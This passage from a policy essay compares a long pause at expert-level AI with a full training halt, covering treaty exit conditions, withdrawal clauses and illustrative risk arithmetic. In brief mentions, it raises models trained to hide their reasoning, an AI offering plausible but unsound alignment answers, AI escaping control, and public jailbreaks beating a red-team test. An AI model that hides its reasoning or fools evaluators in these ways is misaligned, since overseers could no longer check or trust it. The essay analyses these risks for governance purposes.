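Nate Soares fears that using the time for alignment research could make things worse. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he says the honest conclusion of research on modern methods would probably be that people should not use them to build superintelligence. He doubts people would listen. Everyone who had spent years preparing for superintelligence would be disappointed by an AI that gave this answer and pleased by one that offered a plausible solution. If they could not tell good alignment research from bad, they might well pick the answer they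 wanted.

Having expert-level AI at all is also a risk. Lifland accepts that Plan A is more likely than Plan S to cause a catastrophe because somebody misjudged how quickly it was safe to proceed. Dozens of companies would have to use good safeguards for years, and a critic considers it quite likely that some would train their models in ways that teach them to hide their reasoning. A pause on training is simpler and therefore harder to get wrong.

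A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* doubts that the long pause at expert level is possible. Once millions of AI systems as good as the best human experts are working, he expects superintelligence within a few years, long before 2040. Plan A would forbid those systems from working on superintelligence, but their ordinary research would involve understanding AI better, and knowledge that made AI safer could also make it more capable.

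Getting closer to superintelligence might also make the deal less stable. A ban on training new models is a natural place to stop, and everyone can understand it. Once governments have moved past it, they may not find another stopping point as obvious. Lifland guesses instead that better AI would help a deal survive, and nobody has tested either view.

People could also use a halt for other kinds of safety work. A participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed to theoretical researchers, including some at MIRI, who are looking for a different way to design AI and need hardly any compute. Under a halt, they could work for decades without AI developers racing ahead of them. Another participant suggested using the time to make people more intelligent, so that they could solve problems that today's researchers can't.

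One of the scenario's authors replied that a large increase in the whole world's intelligence was very unlikely even within 60 years. He added that many of the people now racing to build superintelligence are already highly intelligent. His reply is a convincing objection to human enhancement as a near-term plan, but it does not affect the case for theoretical research.

One of Lifland's critics thinks Plan S might be slightly worse than Plan A at preventing extinction but better at keeping people from permanently losing control over their future. He expects that under Plan A, humanity would survive but get only a tiny share of what it could have had. Someone who counted that as a catastrophe would judge Plan A much more harshly than someone who counted only deaths.

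### How each regime would end

Past treaties offer little guidance on when to lift limits on AI. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear weapons, warships, missile defence, biological weapons, climate change and the ozone layer. None set out conditions under which the whole agreement would end. They mainly covered what should happen if a member wanted to leave before the agreement had achieved its aim.

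An AI agreement needs more than this if its members expect to resume development. Finke suggests judging a condition for relaxing the limits by whether it reflects the real danger, whether everyone can tell when it has been met, how much freedom it leaves governments and whether earlier treaties have used something similar. He puts accuracy first. His ratings show why it is hard to achieve:

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Main weakness |
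|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Companies can prepare to race as soon as the limits expire |
| An extraordinary event that leads a country to withdraw | Low | Low | Other countries may reject its reasons |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Safe use of existing AI shows little about more capable AI |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Governments may never agree to create it |
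| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Experts have no settled way to measure it |

The last condition comes closest to what people want to know, but a developer can appear to meet it when it hasn't. Finke describes an AI company's test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers, and nobody succeeded on all ten test cases. When the company opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Relaxing a treaty's limits on the basis of the first result would have been premature.

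Finke recommends postponing the decision because nobody can yet write a good condition for relaxing a limit on training compute. Governments would limit the compute used for training for five years and set up an organisation to propose conditions. These would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

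The weak point is that the countries might not agree on an extension either. Under Finke's proposal, the limits would apparently then lapse, so a country that wanted to resume development could just refuse to extend them. Under MIRI's draft, the halt continues until the United States and China both agree to change it, which favours whichever country wants to wait. What happens by default could matter more than how the conditions are worded, since deadlock is quite likely.

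Finke would also let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose four months because that is about how long the fastest frontier data centre took to build, and he wanted members to be able to stay ahead of an outsider that was building one. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause. Four months is short notice if the United States or China leaves, because that country would already have the data centres and the other members would have little time to do anything except prepare for a race.

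MIRI's draft is much stricter. Under its withdrawal clause, *Article XV*, a country that leaves must give up or permanently disable its large groups of AI chips and its equipment for making them. The other members can still act against it if credible evidence suggests it is working towards superintelligence. These terms would make leaving safer for everyone else, but they might make a government reluctant to join. Finke warns that members are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little freedom.

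Finke quotes three of the conditions that Scher and colleagues set for lifting the halt they propose: agreement among experts that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous AI, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. Each is sensible, but together they would be very hard to meet. If the global project required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the halt in force by refusing.

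The last of these conditions supports a common criticism of halts, because a cautious global project that builds more capable AI is a permissive regime. Lifland makes the same point about Plan S, arguing that if people eventually want to resume development, they will need a regime that can manage it. They would need monitors in data centres, reviewers who could judge safety cases and a way to settle disputes, all of which supporters of a halt consider unreliable today.

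Delay could still make that regime safer. Engineers would have years to test the monitors, and governments could start by allowing only a few projects and a small number of chips. Lifland expects the extra time and slower pace to help. But some of the necessary skills come only with practice. Reviewers who had spent 20 years without a new frontier model to examine might be no better at judging one, and many of today's experts would have retired by then.

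Restarting AI development could itself be dangerous if people had kept making chips during the halt. Developers could use all those chips as soon as the limits were lifted, and AI might improve very suddenly. Governments that foresaw this might keep extending the halt. Removing the chips, as Krueger proposes, would avoid this sudden improvement because developers would have to rebuild the industry first.

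Some authors that Finke cites would never allow certain levels of AI capability, so their agreement would have to last indefinitely, even as better chips and algorithms made forbidden AI easier to build in secret. Lifland thinks Plan S should aim to reach superintelligence within roughly 30 to 100 years, even if the deal were very stable. He worries about secret projects, and about pandemics and nuclear wars that a well-behaved superintelligence might prevent.

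Plan A also faces the problem of deciding when to end. Its long pause ends when governments are very confident that they can trust AI, which is also a judgment about progress in safety. But under Plan A, governments would make that judgment with help from expert-level AI and under pressure from an economy that already depended on such systems.

### Adding up the risks

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates the chance of a "great future" at 95 percent after ten well-managed years of Plan A, 50 percent after a ten-year slowdown that relies on strict compute caps, and 20 percent with no slowdown. The comparison is lopsided because the first estimate assumes that governments follow Plan A well, while the second assumes that they cannot even exempt safety research from the caps. The comparison also omits a well-run halt.

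The estimates for the two slowdowns also assume that each lasts ten years, although the same post gives a deal a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously weakening by then. If a failed deal left the same 20 percent chance of a great future as no slowdown, the overall chance would be about 58 percent under Plan A and 35 percent under the compute caps, which would halve Plan A's lead.

A fairer comparison would include every way an agreement could end. Let D be the chance of a catastrophe while the deal holds, C the chance that the deal collapses first and E the chance that it ends in an orderly way. These add up to 100 percent. If R₁ is the risk of catastrophe after a collapse and R₂ the risk after an orderly exit, the total risk is

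D + C × R₁ + E × R₂

All the numbers in the following table are invented to show how the answer could go either way:

| | D | C | R₁ | E | R₂ | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan S, in both cases | 1% | 50% | 60% | 49% | 10% | 35.9% |
| Plan A, if AI helps a lot with safety | 5% | 45% | 40% | 50% | 5% | 25.5% |
| Plan A, if AI helps little | 10% | 45% | 65% | 45% | 10% | 43.8% |

In the first case, Plan A is better even though it is five times as dangerous as Plan S while the deal holds, because years of good safety research make both a later race and an orderly exit less dangerous. In the second case, Plan S is better because the research achieves little, expert-level AI causes more trouble during the deal, and the extra chips make a race more dangerous if the deal collapses.

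More than half of the difference between the two versions of Plan A comes from the race that would follow if the deal collapsed, so it matters a great deal whether Plan A's data centres would actually be destroyed in that case. If they survived, the faster race that Davidson fears could cancel out much of the benefit of the safety research.

The stability of a halt matters just as much. With the other numbers unchanged, Plan S would beat even the successful version of Plan A if its chance of collapse were below about 29 percent. Supporters of dismantling the chip industry could reasonably hope for a chance that low, and a slower restart would also reduce the risk after a collapse. However, Lifland guesses that Plan S would be less stable than Plan A, but he was considering a halt of a few years that might leave the chips in place.

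Secret projects could increase the risk under either plan. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives about a 20 percent chance that a secret project would overtake the legal ones under Plan A, or come close enough to force governments to abandon their schedule. The formula also leaves out the drawbacks of delay, which would count against whichever plan took longer.

Both plans do poorly against a fixed ceiling on risk. If an agreement has a 48 percent chance of failing within ten years, total risk can stay below 1 percent only if the risk after a failure is about 2 percent or less. Few people who want an agreement think an AI race would be that safe. To keep total risk below the 15 percent that Kokotajlo gives for Plan A, the risk after a failure would have to be no more than about 31 percent, even if nothing else went wrong.
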